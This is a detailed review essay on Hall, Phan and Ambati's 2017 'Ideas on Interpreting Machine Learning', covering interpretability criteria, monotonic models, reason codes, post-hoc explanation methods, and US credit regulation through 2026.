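# "Ideas on Interpreting Machine Learning" by Patrick Hall, Wen Phan and SriSatish Ambati (2017)

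## What the essay set out to do and how it classifies explanations

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained model makes its predictions. It matters most when someone is accountable for a prediction, as a bank is when it refuses a loan. *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (Hall, Phan and Ambati, 2017) surveys the techniques available to an analyst in that position. The technical publisher O'Reilly put the essay online on 15 March 2017. It has three authors but is written in the first person singular, and the "I" is Hall.

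All three worked for H2O.ai, a software company in Mountain View, California. SriSatish Ambati was its co-founder and chief executive. Hall had joined in 2016 from SAS Institute, an older statistical software company, according to his *Curriculum vitae*. Wen Phan was a senior solutions architect who designed systems with customers, according to O'Reilly's page *Wen Phan*. H2O.ai gave away its core software under an open-source licence and earned its money from support. Aslett (2015), in *H2O.ai raises $20m series B*, a report for the firm 451 Research, cited the company's own figures that 5,000 businesses used the software and 1 to 2 per cent of them paid. New customers that year included Capital One, Progressive, Transamerica and Zurich Insurance. Banks and insurers answer to regulators for their models, so a company selling them machine learning had a commercial reason to show that people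 could explain it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a talk based on the essay, Hall recalled that the team spent about three months reading the literature before it began to write interpretability software.

Some of the essay's material appeared in earlier work. *The Evolution of Analytics* (Hall, Phan and Whitson, 2016) described how established companies were adding machine learning to their existing analysis, with one case from healthcare and one from finance. *Predictive Modeling: Striking a Balance Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, which Hall wrote for O'Reilly in 2016 while still at SAS, is closer to the essay. It recommends penalized regression, small ensembles, surrogate models and partial dependence plots, all of which reappear in the essay, but it has no scheme for classifying them.

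The 2017 essay is written for analysts and data scientists in banking, insurance and other regulated industries. Hall, Phan and Ambati write that for decades they relied on linear models and gave up a little accuracy to do so. Competition now pushes them towards methods that predict better but are harder to explain. The essay's three parts cover ways to look at the data, ways to improve models that remain simple enough to read, and ways to explain complex models after training.

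### What a response function is

Take a bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will default. For each past borrower it knows the savings balance, the share of income that went on existing debts, and the length of the credit history. Training a model on those records produces a rule that turns the three inputs into a probability. Hall calls the rule a response function. In a linear model it might look like this:

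probability of default = 0.20 − 0.004 × savings (in thousands of dollars) + 0.30 × debt share − 0.005 × years of credit history

An applicant with $5,000 in savings, 40 per cent of income going on debt and four years of history gets 0.28. A more typical applicant, with $15,000, 25 per cent and ten years, gets 0.165. The coefficients account for the whole gap of 0.115: debt contributes 0.045, savings 0.040 and history 0.030. If the bank refuses the first applicant, it can name the debt burden as the main ground. Lenders call a short stated ground of this kind a reason code. Each coefficient also holds for everyone, so another thousand dollars of savings lowers the predicted risk by 0.4 percentage points whoever applies. (Lenders usually pass such a sum through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1, as in logistic regression. The directions stay the same, and Hall puts logistic regression in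 the same easy class.)

A gradient boosting machine adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. One tree might add 0.02 for applicants with savings under $3,000 and a debt share over 35 per cent. Another might subtract 0.01 for anyone with more than seven years of history, unless savings exceed $20,000. A model made of 500 such trees has no single coefficient for savings. Another thousand dollars may change the prediction a lot or not at all, depending on how many thresholds it crosses and on the applicant's debts and history. It may even raise the predicted risk if the training records include several defaulters with large balances. An analyst can print all 500 trees, but they don't provide a short explanation to give the applicant.

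### The four criteria

The essay sorts techniques by four criteria. Its opening lists complexity, scope, understanding and trust, while its conclusion combines understanding and trust into one criterion and adds the range of models a technique works on.

Complexity refers to the shape of the response function. Linear, monotonic functions are the easiest to explain. A function is monotonic if, with the other inputs fixed, raising an input can move the prediction in only one direction. These functions yield both reason codes and a ranking of the inputs by importance. Nonlinear, monotonic functions are harder to explain. For example, savings might matter a great deal below $5,000 and hardly at all above $50,000, but having more never counts against anyone. No single coefficient describes the effect, but reason codes are usually still possible, and Hall considers such models often suitable for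 regulated use. Functions that are neither linear nor monotonic are the hardest to explain, and most machine learning algorithms produce them. For these, the analyst typically gets only an importance ranking, which rarely shows even the direction of an effect.

In the talk, Hall added that the team came to think monotonicity probably mattered more than linearity. The loan example supports this, because a refused applicant wants to know what counted against the application and what would improve it. If raising an input can only move the prediction in one direction, the lender can explain much of that even where the size of the effect varies.

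The second criterion, scope, separates global explanations, which describe how a model behaves over all its data, from local ones, which cover a single prediction or a group of similar cases. A group might be the customers in one postal area or the top tenth of predicted risks. Hall expects local explanations to be more accurate, because a small region of a complicated function is more likely to be nearly straight. The talk supports this with the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes. But the theorem does not imply that small regions are nearly straight, because it allows polynomials of any degree. A curve looks straight close up only if it is smooth there. A boosted-tree function is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one, so a straight line fitted to a small region shows the general trend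 but can miss the jump that decided a particular case. Hall's expectation is a sensible rule of thumb, but an analyst has to check it each time.

A technique is model-agnostic if it works on any type of model and model-specific if it relies on the internals of one type. Model-agnostic tools let a bank replace its boosted trees with a neural network and keep the same form of explanation. In the talk, Hall said these tools were harder to build and, with some hesitation, that they were a little more useful.

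The last criterion is what a technique adds to understanding and trust. The essay defines understanding as insight into a model's mechanism or its answers, and trust as confidence that the model is dependable. It shows that people can have one without the other. A firm may trust a model that has made money for years even though no one fully understands it, and an engineer may understand a model well enough to know that it will fail.

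After each group of techniques the essay repeats the same questions and answers them. Treeinterpreter, an open-source package, makes a compact example. It splits the prediction of a decision tree, or of a random forest (an average of many trees), into the average over the training data plus a contribution from each input. For the refused applicant it might start from 0.165, add 0.06 for debt, 0.04 for savings and 0.01 for history, and arrive at 0.275. Hall's answers come to this:

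- Is it global or local? Both: global when the analyst averages the contributions over many records, local when they concern one prediction.
- What complexity of function can it help explain? The usually nonlinear, non-monotonic functions that trees and forests produce.
- How does it enhance understanding? It displays the inputs in order of their average contribution.
- How does it enhance trust? The contributions agree with expert knowledge or reasonable expectation, they stay stable when the analyst slightly corrupts the data, and they change in plausible ways over time or in simulated scenarios.

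None of the questions is about model type, though the essay notes in passing that treeinterpreter is model-specific. The answer on trust recurs with small changes for nearly every technique in the third part, and it combines two different tests, stability and agreement with expectation. An analyst can measure stability. Agreement with expectation compares the explanation with what the analyst already believes, so an explanation can pass that test and still misdescribe the model.

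### Seeing the data first

In the first part of the essay, Hall, Phan and Ambati argue that analysts who know what structure their data contain can check whether a model has picked it up. Tables with more than a few columns hide that structure, and plots of one or two variables miss the combined effects that machine learning models learn automatically. The three authors therefore prefer plots that show a whole data set in two dimensions.

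Glyphs are small symbols whose colour, texture or alignment represents a value. The essay's example uses coloured circles to show the operating systems and browsers of a website's visitors. Windows with Internet Explorer and OS X with Safari form two visible groups. Automated visitors appear in red and stand out, though Hall notes that they don't for a colour-blind reader.

A correlation graph shows the columns of a data set, whereas glyphs show its rows. In Hall's example, which uses home loan data, each variable is a dot, and a line joins two variables if their correlation exceeds a threshold. Thicker lines mark stronger correlations, larger dots have more connections, and colour marks groups of related variables. Hall expects a good model to use one or two variables from each of the main groups and to give little weight to an isolated one such as CHANNEL_R. He would trust a model less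 if it ranked CHANNEL_R highly.

A variable that looks isolated in the graph may still have a strong but curved relation to default, because the graph uses Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. The graph is a good guide to redundant variables, but the talk also treats its links as the interactions a model should learn. An interaction means that the effect of one input on the outcome depends on another. Two inputs can interact strongly without being correlated at all, so the graph is a poor guide to interactions.

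Two-dimensional projections plot the rows of a data set as points. The example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a list of 784 numbers. Principal components analysis, which finds the straight-line directions along which the data vary most, separates the zeros from the ones but leaves most other digits overlapping. The second plot comes from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. All ten digits form clusters in this plot, with similar-looking digits close together. A few odd digits stand apart in both plots, and in the talk Hall took such agreement as good evidence that a point is a real outlier. An analyst can use a projection to check a model by colouring the points by the model's output and seeing whether known groups receive the right labels. A model of marketing segments,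 for instance, should put older, richer customers well away from younger, poorer ones.

The essay puts partial dependence plots and residual plots under the same heading, although both need a trained model. In the talk, Hall calls them model visualizations.

### What was borrowed, and whether the scheme holds together

Hall said in the talk that the team kept coming across the distinction between global and local explanations in its reading. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had also made the case for model-agnostic methods in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). They argued that treating the model as a black box lets its builder use whatever predicts best and fit the explanation to the reader. They cited one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. They also conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands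 an exact explanation. Many of the essay's readers work under such demands, so it has a separate part for models that people can read directly.

Hall describes the ranking by shape as the team's own, though its two ends have clear precedents. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traces the common preference for linear models over neural networks to a 2012 paper by Lou and colleagues. Ribeiro and colleagues take the trade-off between a model's flexibility and its interpretability from Freitas (2014), who had also discussed monotonicity constraints as a way to make classifiers easier to understand. The essay's additions are to treat the middle step as its own class, tied to reason codes, and to use the whole scale to sort techniques.

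Lipton's paper appeared nine months before the essay and contains the most serious objection to any such scale. Lipton argues that "interpretability" refers to several distinct properties, and that a model can have one without the others. A person may be able to work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time (simulatability), give each input and coefficient a plain meaning (decomposability), or prove that training will settle on a single solution (algorithmic transparency). Explanations produced after training are different again, because they may be useful without revealing how the model works. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too large to work through by hand, and a compact neural network may be easier, but the essay's scale puts that linear model on the same step as one with three inputs. Coefficients are also harder to interpret than the loan example suggests. Lipton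 points out that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in *Communications of the ACM* concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term.

Lipton also questions what trust means. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust without an explanation. If it means feeling at ease with a model, an explanation can provide that without improving the model. Hall's working definition, dependability, is close to the first sense, but the essay also mentions people's "basic, emotional needs" to understand and trust models, which is the second.

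Murdoch, Singh and colleagues offered a different scheme in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019). They divide methods into model-based ones, which restrict the model so that people can read it, and post-hoc ones, which extract information from a trained model. This split matches the second and third parts of the essay, but their standards for judging an interpretation differ more from the essay's. They say an interpretation should come from a model that fits the data (predictive accuracy), correctly capture what the model has learned (descriptive accuracy), and give a particular audience insight into its problem (relevancy). A patient, a doctor and a statistician may need different accounts of the same model. Descriptive accuracy is the standard most clearly missing from Hall's repeated questions. Those questions concern what a technique covers and how it might reassure people, not how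 closely its output matches the model, although the essay does warn that surrogate models carry few theoretical guarantees.

In the essay's defence, it never offers a theory of interpretability. Hall calls the four criteria "a useful ontology", tells readers to mix and match, and in the talk describes part of the material as a collection of tricks. An analyst who needs reason codes for individual refusals from a boosted-tree model can use the scheme to find local techniques that handle non-monotonic functions, without first defining interpretability. This defence works well for complexity, scope and model type, which anyone can look up for a given technique, but less well for trust. The claim that a technique enhances trust is empirical, and sorting techniques into groups doesn't test it.

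## The case for models simple enough to read

The essay's second part is for analysts who must answer to a regulator or a customer and can't do so with an ordinary machine learning model. Hall and colleagues advise them to restrict the model before training it, so that its response function stays linear and monotonic, or at least monotonic. A lender, for example, can then read the reasons for refusing a loan directly from the model.

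### Regression with small extensions

Penalized regression keeps the linear formula of the loan example and changes how training chooses the coefficients. Ordinary regression minimises the squared prediction errors. Elastic net, the version that combines two kinds of penalty, minimises

squared errors + a × (sum of absolute coefficients) + b × (sum of squared coefficients)

where a and b set the strength of the penalties. The penalty on absolute values, known as L1 or LASSO, pushes the coefficients of unneeded inputs to exactly zero. The penalty on squares, L2 or ridge, keeps coefficients steady when inputs overlap, as savings and total assets do. Hall recommends the method for business data with many correlated columns, even more columns than rows. It doesn't always supply the p-values and confidence intervals that come with ordinary regression.

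A generalized additive model replaces some or all of the coefficients with curves:

prediction = constant + f₁(savings) + f₂(debt share) + f₃(years of credit history)

An analyst can plot each curve and read it. If reviewers won't accept a fitted curve, Hall, Phan and Ambati suggest replacing it with a simple function of similar shape, such as a logarithm. The curves don't have to be monotonic, so the one for savings may still slope the wrong way in places.

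Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its average. Hall, Phan and Ambati present it as a way to treat low-value and high-value customers differently. That description is loose, because a line fitted to the 90th percentile of spending describes people who spend a lot compared with others who have the same inputs, and they may still spend little overall.

The essay also suggests combining a few well-understood models. If extra savings never raise the predicted risk in any of three models, they can't raise a weighted average of the three, as long as no weight is negative. The essay's example doesn't have this guarantee, because it feeds the predictions of two decision trees and a linear regression into another decision tree, which can reverse the direction of an input's effect. Hall checks for this with a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average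 prediction changes with one input. But the average can fall steadily while the predictions for some applicants rise, so a steadily falling plot doesn't prove that the model is monotonic.

When a machine learning model still clearly outperforms the regression, Hall, Phan and Ambati propose using a decision tree as a guide. Inputs directly above or below one another in the tree often interact, and the analyst can add those combinations to the regression by hand. Each addition makes the formula harder to read, and they warn that many additions will make it extremely complex.

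### How monotonicity constraints work

Monotonicity constraints let an analyst keep using boosted trees or a neural network, but require the prediction to move in only one direction as a constrained input increases. A decision tree grows by testing possible splits of the records and keeping the most useful one. If predicted risk must not rise with savings, the algorithm rejects any split on savings that gives the group with more savings a higher average default rate.

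The essay's explanation ends with that rule, which isn't enough on its own. Suppose a tree splits at $5,000 of savings, with average default rates of 30 per cent below and 20 per cent above. Each branch then splits on debt. Below $5,000, the predicted rates are 10 per cent for low-debt applicants and 50 per cent for high-debt applicants. Above it, they are 15 and 25 per cent. Every split follows the permitted direction, yet a low-debt applicant's predicted default rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent when their savings grow from $4,000 to $6,000. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, prevents this by passing limits down the tree. It takes the midpoint between the two branches' averages, here 25 per cent, and keeps all later predictions at or above it on the low-savings side and at or below it on the high-savings side. A boosted model adds up its trees' predictions, so if every tree respects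 the direction, the whole model does too.

For a neural network, the essay describes a single hidden layer with positive weights:

output = v₁ × s(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + c₁) + v₂ × s(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + c₂) + …

The function s always increases, and training keeps every v and w positive. Raising x₁ therefore raises each bracket, each s and the total. The analyst first has to prepare the inputs so that an increase in any of them should raise the total, for example by replacing savings with the shortfall below some target. Hall calls this preparation tedious trial and error and notes that other designs, including constrained trees, usually avoid it.

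In *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, Hall and Gill (2018) describe NeuroDecision, a constrained neural network in commercial use that the credit bureau Equifax built to score applicants. They report that it predicts somewhat better than conventional regression and still produces reason codes. They cite an Equifax blog post and Hall's own earlier report for O'Reilly, which are thin evidence for the size of the gain.

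Lenders want the monotonicity constraint partly because regulators may expect it whatever the data show. In the essay's example, one batch of training records happens to contain many defaulters with large savings, and the constraint prevents the model from learning that larger savings raise the risk of default, which would contradict decades of lending experience. This is sensible if the batch is a fluke, but harmful if the experience is wrong. For example, an unused credit card may be a worse sign than one with a small balance, and a model constrained to treat risk as rising with the balance can't represent that. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) tells analysts not to impose monotonicity where they know the real relationship changes direction.

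### Reason codes from points lost

Monotonicity also lets a lender compare every applicant with the same ideal customer, who has the best value of every input. The essay's max-points-lost method ranks reasons by how far the applicant falls short of that ideal on each input. On a scorecard where savings can earn 40 points, credit history 35 and card use 25, an applicant might earn 10, 30 and 5. The last two columns below are based on a pass mark of 75 and show what applicants who only just passed earned on average.

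| Input | Maximum | Applicant | Points lost | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall from that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 40 | 10 | 30 | 24 | 14 |
| Credit history | 35 | 30 | 5 | 32 | 2 |
| Card use | 25 | 5 | 20 | 21 | 16 |

Ranked by points lost, the reasons are savings, card use and then history. When the applicant is compared with people who just passed, card use comes first. The difference matters in the United States, where Regulation B governs what lenders tell refused applicants. The official commentary on that rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, allows lenders to pick reasons by comparing the applicant with either the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark or the average of all applicants. It also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. Max-points-lost measures from the maximum,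 so a lender that uses it has to check that it usually picks the same reasons as one of the two named methods.

The method also works best on a scorecard, where each input has its own points. In a boosted-tree model, the effect of low savings may depend on debt, in which case savings has no fixed number of points.

Hall and colleagues overstate what monotonicity guarantees. They write that under a monotonic model nobody granted a loan could have lower savings than somebody refused one. Suppose a model adds savings and income to get a score, with a pass mark of 10. An applicant with savings of 1 and income of 10 scores 11 and passes, while another with savings of 5 and income of 2 scores 7 and fails. The model is monotonic in both inputs, but the applicant with lower savings gets the loan. The claim is guaranteed only if the refused applicant is at least as good on every other input.

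The correct guarantee is still useful. If nothing else changes, extra savings can never turn an approval into a refusal. But a monotonic function can be flat, so a lender that gives "savings" as a reason for refusing a loan can't promise that saving more will lead to approval.

### A constrained model of credit-card default

Hall applied these ideas to a public data set of credit-card customers, with amounts in New Taiwan dollars, to predict who would default the next month. He held back 30 per cent of the customers for validation and trained a monotonic XGBoost model with trees up to 15 levels deep. Training could run for 1,000 rounds but stopped early, with the best result after 100. The model's AUC on the validation set was 0.781. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hall gives no score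 for an unconstrained model, so we can't tell how the constraints affected performance.

To explain the model, Hall trained a three-level surrogate tree on its predictions, with an average R-squared of 0.86, meaning that the small tree accounted for 86 per cent of their variation. It showed a sharp rise in predicted risk once a customer's latest payment was two months late. For one customer at the 90th percentile of risk, Hall used Shapley values, not max-points-lost, to derive three likely reason codes:

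- the most recent payment was two months late
- the fourth most recent payment was two months late
- the third most recent payment was zero

A customer could understand and dispute any of these, but no one could work through the model behind them by hand, so it fails Lipton's first test of interpretability. It adds up about a hundred trees, each 15 levels deep. A tree of that depth can have as many as 32,768 leaves, although the limited number of customers keeps the real number lower. People can rely on one property of the model, the direction of each effect, but they need the surrogate tree and the Shapley values for the rest, so it is better described as restricted than as readable.

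In 2017, Hall, Phan and Ambati called nonlinear, monotonic models "highly interpretable". Hall and Gill lowered the rating to medium in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* (2019), the second edition of the 2018 booklet, though they still listed monotonic boosted trees among "white-box" models. The medium rating fits the credit-card case better.

Another weakness in the case is that Hall set the direction of each constraint from the correlation between that input and default in the data. The essay defended constraints as protection against a misleading sample, but a sample with many rich defaulters could produce the wrong direction for savings, and the constraint would then force the model to keep that error. Hall does say that analysts may leave weakly correlated inputs unconstrained. To get the protection the essay describes, a lender has to set the directions from expert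 knowledge.

### Does a readable model predict worse?

The essay assumes that linear models usually lose a couple of points of accuracy. In 2018 Hall and Gill called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability "a fundamental trade-off". A year later they wrote that the trade-off "has been broken" and that perhaps it never existed. For the suggestion that it never existed, they cited Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Her paper *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* appeared in 2018, and a longer version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019.

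Rudin argues that for data in tables with meaningful columns, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones once analysts have prepared the data properly. An analyst who can read a model also notices and fixes errors in the data, which improves the next version. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin expects such cases because when many different models fit a data set almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

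The other half of the argument is that explanations made after training can be wrong. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a person refused a loan or parole can't tell whether theirs is wrong. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start.

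This supports less of the 2019 booklet than a reader might assume from the citation. Hall and Gill also say there that tools now exist to make complex systems understandable, including by explanation after training, which is the practice Rudin wants to stop. Their 2018 booklet, published some months before Rudin's paper, bears on Rudin's second point. They argued in it that a linear model offers an exact explanation of an approximate model, and that an approximate explanation of a more exact model may be worth as much or more. That argument is reasonable for an analyst studying how customers behave, but weaker for a refused applicant, who needs to know why this particular model refused this application.

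Hall, Phan and Ambati took the idea that many good models exist from the statistician Leo Breiman, but they drew a different lesson from it than Rudin did. If many models fit equally well, the reasons for the same decision may differ from one model to the next, so analysts should look for explanations that recur across models. Rudin concluded that analysts should search among the good models for a simple one, which is more useful advice for a lender choosing a model. But her argument only makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists, and someone still has to find it.

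In the 2018 paper, Hall answered critics such as Rudin by conceding that people can misuse explanations as faulty safeguards for harmful black boxes. His remedy was to use explanations together with interpretable models, and he recommended interpretable models outright for life- or mission-critical decisions. On lending, this leaves Hall and Rudin little to disagree about except whether a hundred deep monotonic trees count as interpretable. Rudin's 2019 definition lists monotonicity among the constraints that can make a model interpretable, so the answer isn't obvious even by her definition.

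Recent tests have mainly covered generalized additive models. The leading version is the explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each input by boosting and can add terms for pairs of inputs. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 40 data sets. The explainable boosting machine had the best average rank, 2.75, against 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost, both unrestricted boosting methods. On the 24 real-world data sets, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with a mean AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an explainable boosting machine with four added interactions also outranked XGBoost on a set of regression problems. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that a transformer built to show the separate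 effect of each input performed about as well as its unrestricted counterpart.

Other results are less favourable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduced a model that lets an input's curve differ between parts of the data. It closed about a third of the gap between plain additive models and XGBoost, but still performed worse than XGBoost on 11 data sets and at least as well on 3. Plain additive models leave out interactions, which probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies.

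The other difficulty is size. The explainable boosting machine that did so well on 40 data sets had an average of 3,273 components, and the two more compact models proposed in the same paper scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below the leading models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. So on tabular data, models made of curves that people can plot now lose little or no accuracy on average, but models small enough to remember in full still tend to lose some. None of these studies tested monotonic boosted trees, which the essay recommends most highly, and their results favour additive models, which the essay covers in one paragraph.

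### What US rules require in late 2026

The legal case for restricting a model rests on two sets of rules, one of which has become much weaker. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The regulation, as quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank compliance staff, does not let lenders say only that the applicant missed a qualifying score. According to the CFPB commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

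Neither text requires a monotonic model. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long, and it must disclose a true reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The reasons in the notice therefore don't have to be intuitive, which is the essay's ideal, but they must be accurate. Accuracy is easier to ensure when the reasons come straight from the model.

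In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it told them they couldn't simply tick the nearest item on a sample form. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents together that day and, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, did not question their content in the notice. The regulation that the two circulars interpreted still applies.

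A later rule changed Regulation B itself from 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the rule removed liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group more than others. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes concerns refusal notices. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

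The rules on bank model risk have loosened. Hall's 2018 paper and both booklets listed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing models, among the main sources of pressure for interpretability. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticise a bank for not following it. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The bulletin also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

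According to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG, the replacement guidance still includes interpretability measures among the things a bank checks when it validates a model's design. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. A bank that wants to use unrestricted boosted trees for lending now has less to fear from model-risk guidance than it did in 2017, but it still has to send each refused applicant an accurate list of reasons.

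## The case for explaining a complex model after training

The third part of the essay is for analysts who want to keep the more accurate model. Hall and colleagues advise them to examine it with several techniques, since one alone may not adequately explain a very complex function. Partial dependence plots are one such technique.

### Why an approximate explanation may be enough

Hall and Gill argue the case with a model that predicts a customer's purchases from age. Suppose purchases rise until about age 45 and then fall. A straight line fitted to the data is nearly flat, so an exact explanation of the linear model is that age hardly matters, which is misleading about the customers. A machine learning model can follow the curve, so even a rough explanation of it, such as "purchases peak in middle age", is more useful.

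An incomplete explanation can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier got 94 per cent of held-out posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, almost always in the atheism group. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere, while a version trained on cleaned posts reached 69 per cent. The cleaned version had scored lower on the held-out posts, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked the worse model. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then used the explanations to delete misleading words, and improved the classifier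 in about 11 minutes each.

This is good evidence that explanations help people debug models, but it depends on the researchers having other web pages on which to check LIME's explanations.

### Surrogate trees

Call the complex model g and the surrogate h. The analyst runs g on the data, records its predictions, and trains a small decision tree h on the same inputs, with g's predictions in place of the real outcomes. The usual measure of the match is R-squared, as with the credit-card model:

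R² = 1 − Σ(g(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))² / Σ(g(xᵢ) − average of g)²

The analyst then reads the tree as a flow chart of g. Inputs that appear often and near the top are presumably important. The tree can also suggest interactions between inputs.

Hall, Phan and Ambati warn that surrogates have "few, possibly no, theoretical guarantees", but they don't advise readers to measure how well a surrogate fits the complex model. In his 2018 paper, Hall made this measurement a rule and added cross-validation, which shows whether the surrogate tree is stable.

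A high R² shows that the predictions of g and h are close, but not that the two models reach them for the same reasons. If savings and total assets nearly duplicate each other, g may use savings and h may use assets, and their predictions will still agree. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 data sets that models with identical predictive behaviour could receive substantially different attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between trees and linear models. A tree is therefore probably a safer surrogate for boosted trees than a linear regression is, although the essay suggests either.

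### Partial dependence and individual curves

To draw a partial dependence curve for savings, the analyst sets every applicant's savings to $1,000, leaves their other values alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this at $2,000, $3,000 and so on produces a curve:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ g(v, other inputs of applicant i)

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve follows a single applicant and skips the averaging:

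ICEᵢ(v) = g(v, other inputs of applicant i)

The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, and averaging can hide an effect completely. Take g = x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is −1 for half the records and +1 for the other half. When x₁ = v, the average prediction is

½ × (−v) + ½ × v = 0

whatever v is. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, which suggests that x₁ doesn't matter. The ICE curves slope upwards for every record with x₂ = +1 and downwards for every record with x₂ = −1, so x₁ matters for all of them.

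Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE curves with a similar case. They simulated 1,000 records in which one input raised or lowered the outcome by 5 per unit, depending on the sign of another input. Boosted trees learned the pattern, but the partial dependence curve was nearly flat. In real data on Boston house prices, the age of an area's homes also made little difference to the predicted price on average, but the prediction rose with age in areas with larger homes and fell in areas with smaller ones.

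The essay recommends ICE plots where there are "strong relationships between many input variables". This advice is right only if "relationships" means interactions rather than correlations. When income and savings usually rise together, an ICE curve may still include a prediction for an applicant with an income of $15,000 and savings of $200,000. The training data contain few such people, if any, so the prediction is unreliable. Partial dependence has the same weakness. Hall suggests comparing the curve with a histogram of the input, which reveals rare values but not rare combinations of values.

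### LIME in the essay and in the original

LIME fits a surrogate around a single case x. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the simple model h that minimises

Σ π(z) × (g(z) − h(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where each z is a sample and π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²), so samples close to x count most. For a text classifier, the procedure is:

1. Delete words from the document at random, thousands of times.
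2. Run the complex model on each altered version.
3. Weight the versions by their closeness to the original document.
4. Choose a limited number of words with LASSO, and fit a linear model to them.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

The essay's procedure starts from a set of "explainable records" that the analyst finds, simulates or creates. The complex model scores these records, and the analyst fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to records closer to the case being explained. The original method perturbs the case itself, whereas the essay also allows an analyst to explain one customer using other existing customers. Existing customers provide realistic data, whereas Hall later warned that generated samples can contain a lot of data unlike anything in the training set, which distorts the local model's intercept. But few existing customers resemble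 an unusual applicant, so the fitted line may mostly describe people who are quite different.

In its first test, LIME recovered over 90 per cent of the words that two classifiers of book and DVD reviews had used. Ribeiro and colleagues knew which words these were because the classifiers were simple, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, each using at most ten words per review. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well LIME explains boosted trees with dozens of correlated financial inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest showing users an estimate of faithfulness, advice that the essay omits.

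### Leaving out one input

The essay's version of leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores an applicant once, then again for each input with that input set to missing, zero or its average. The most important input is the one with the largest

|g(x) − g(x with input j blanked out)|

The original method, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), differs in two ways. It trains the model again without input j, and it measures the change in error instead of the change in the prediction:

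Δⱼ = |y − prediction of the model retrained without j| − |y − prediction of the full model|

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines LOCO in the same way, as the extra loss from dropping an input.

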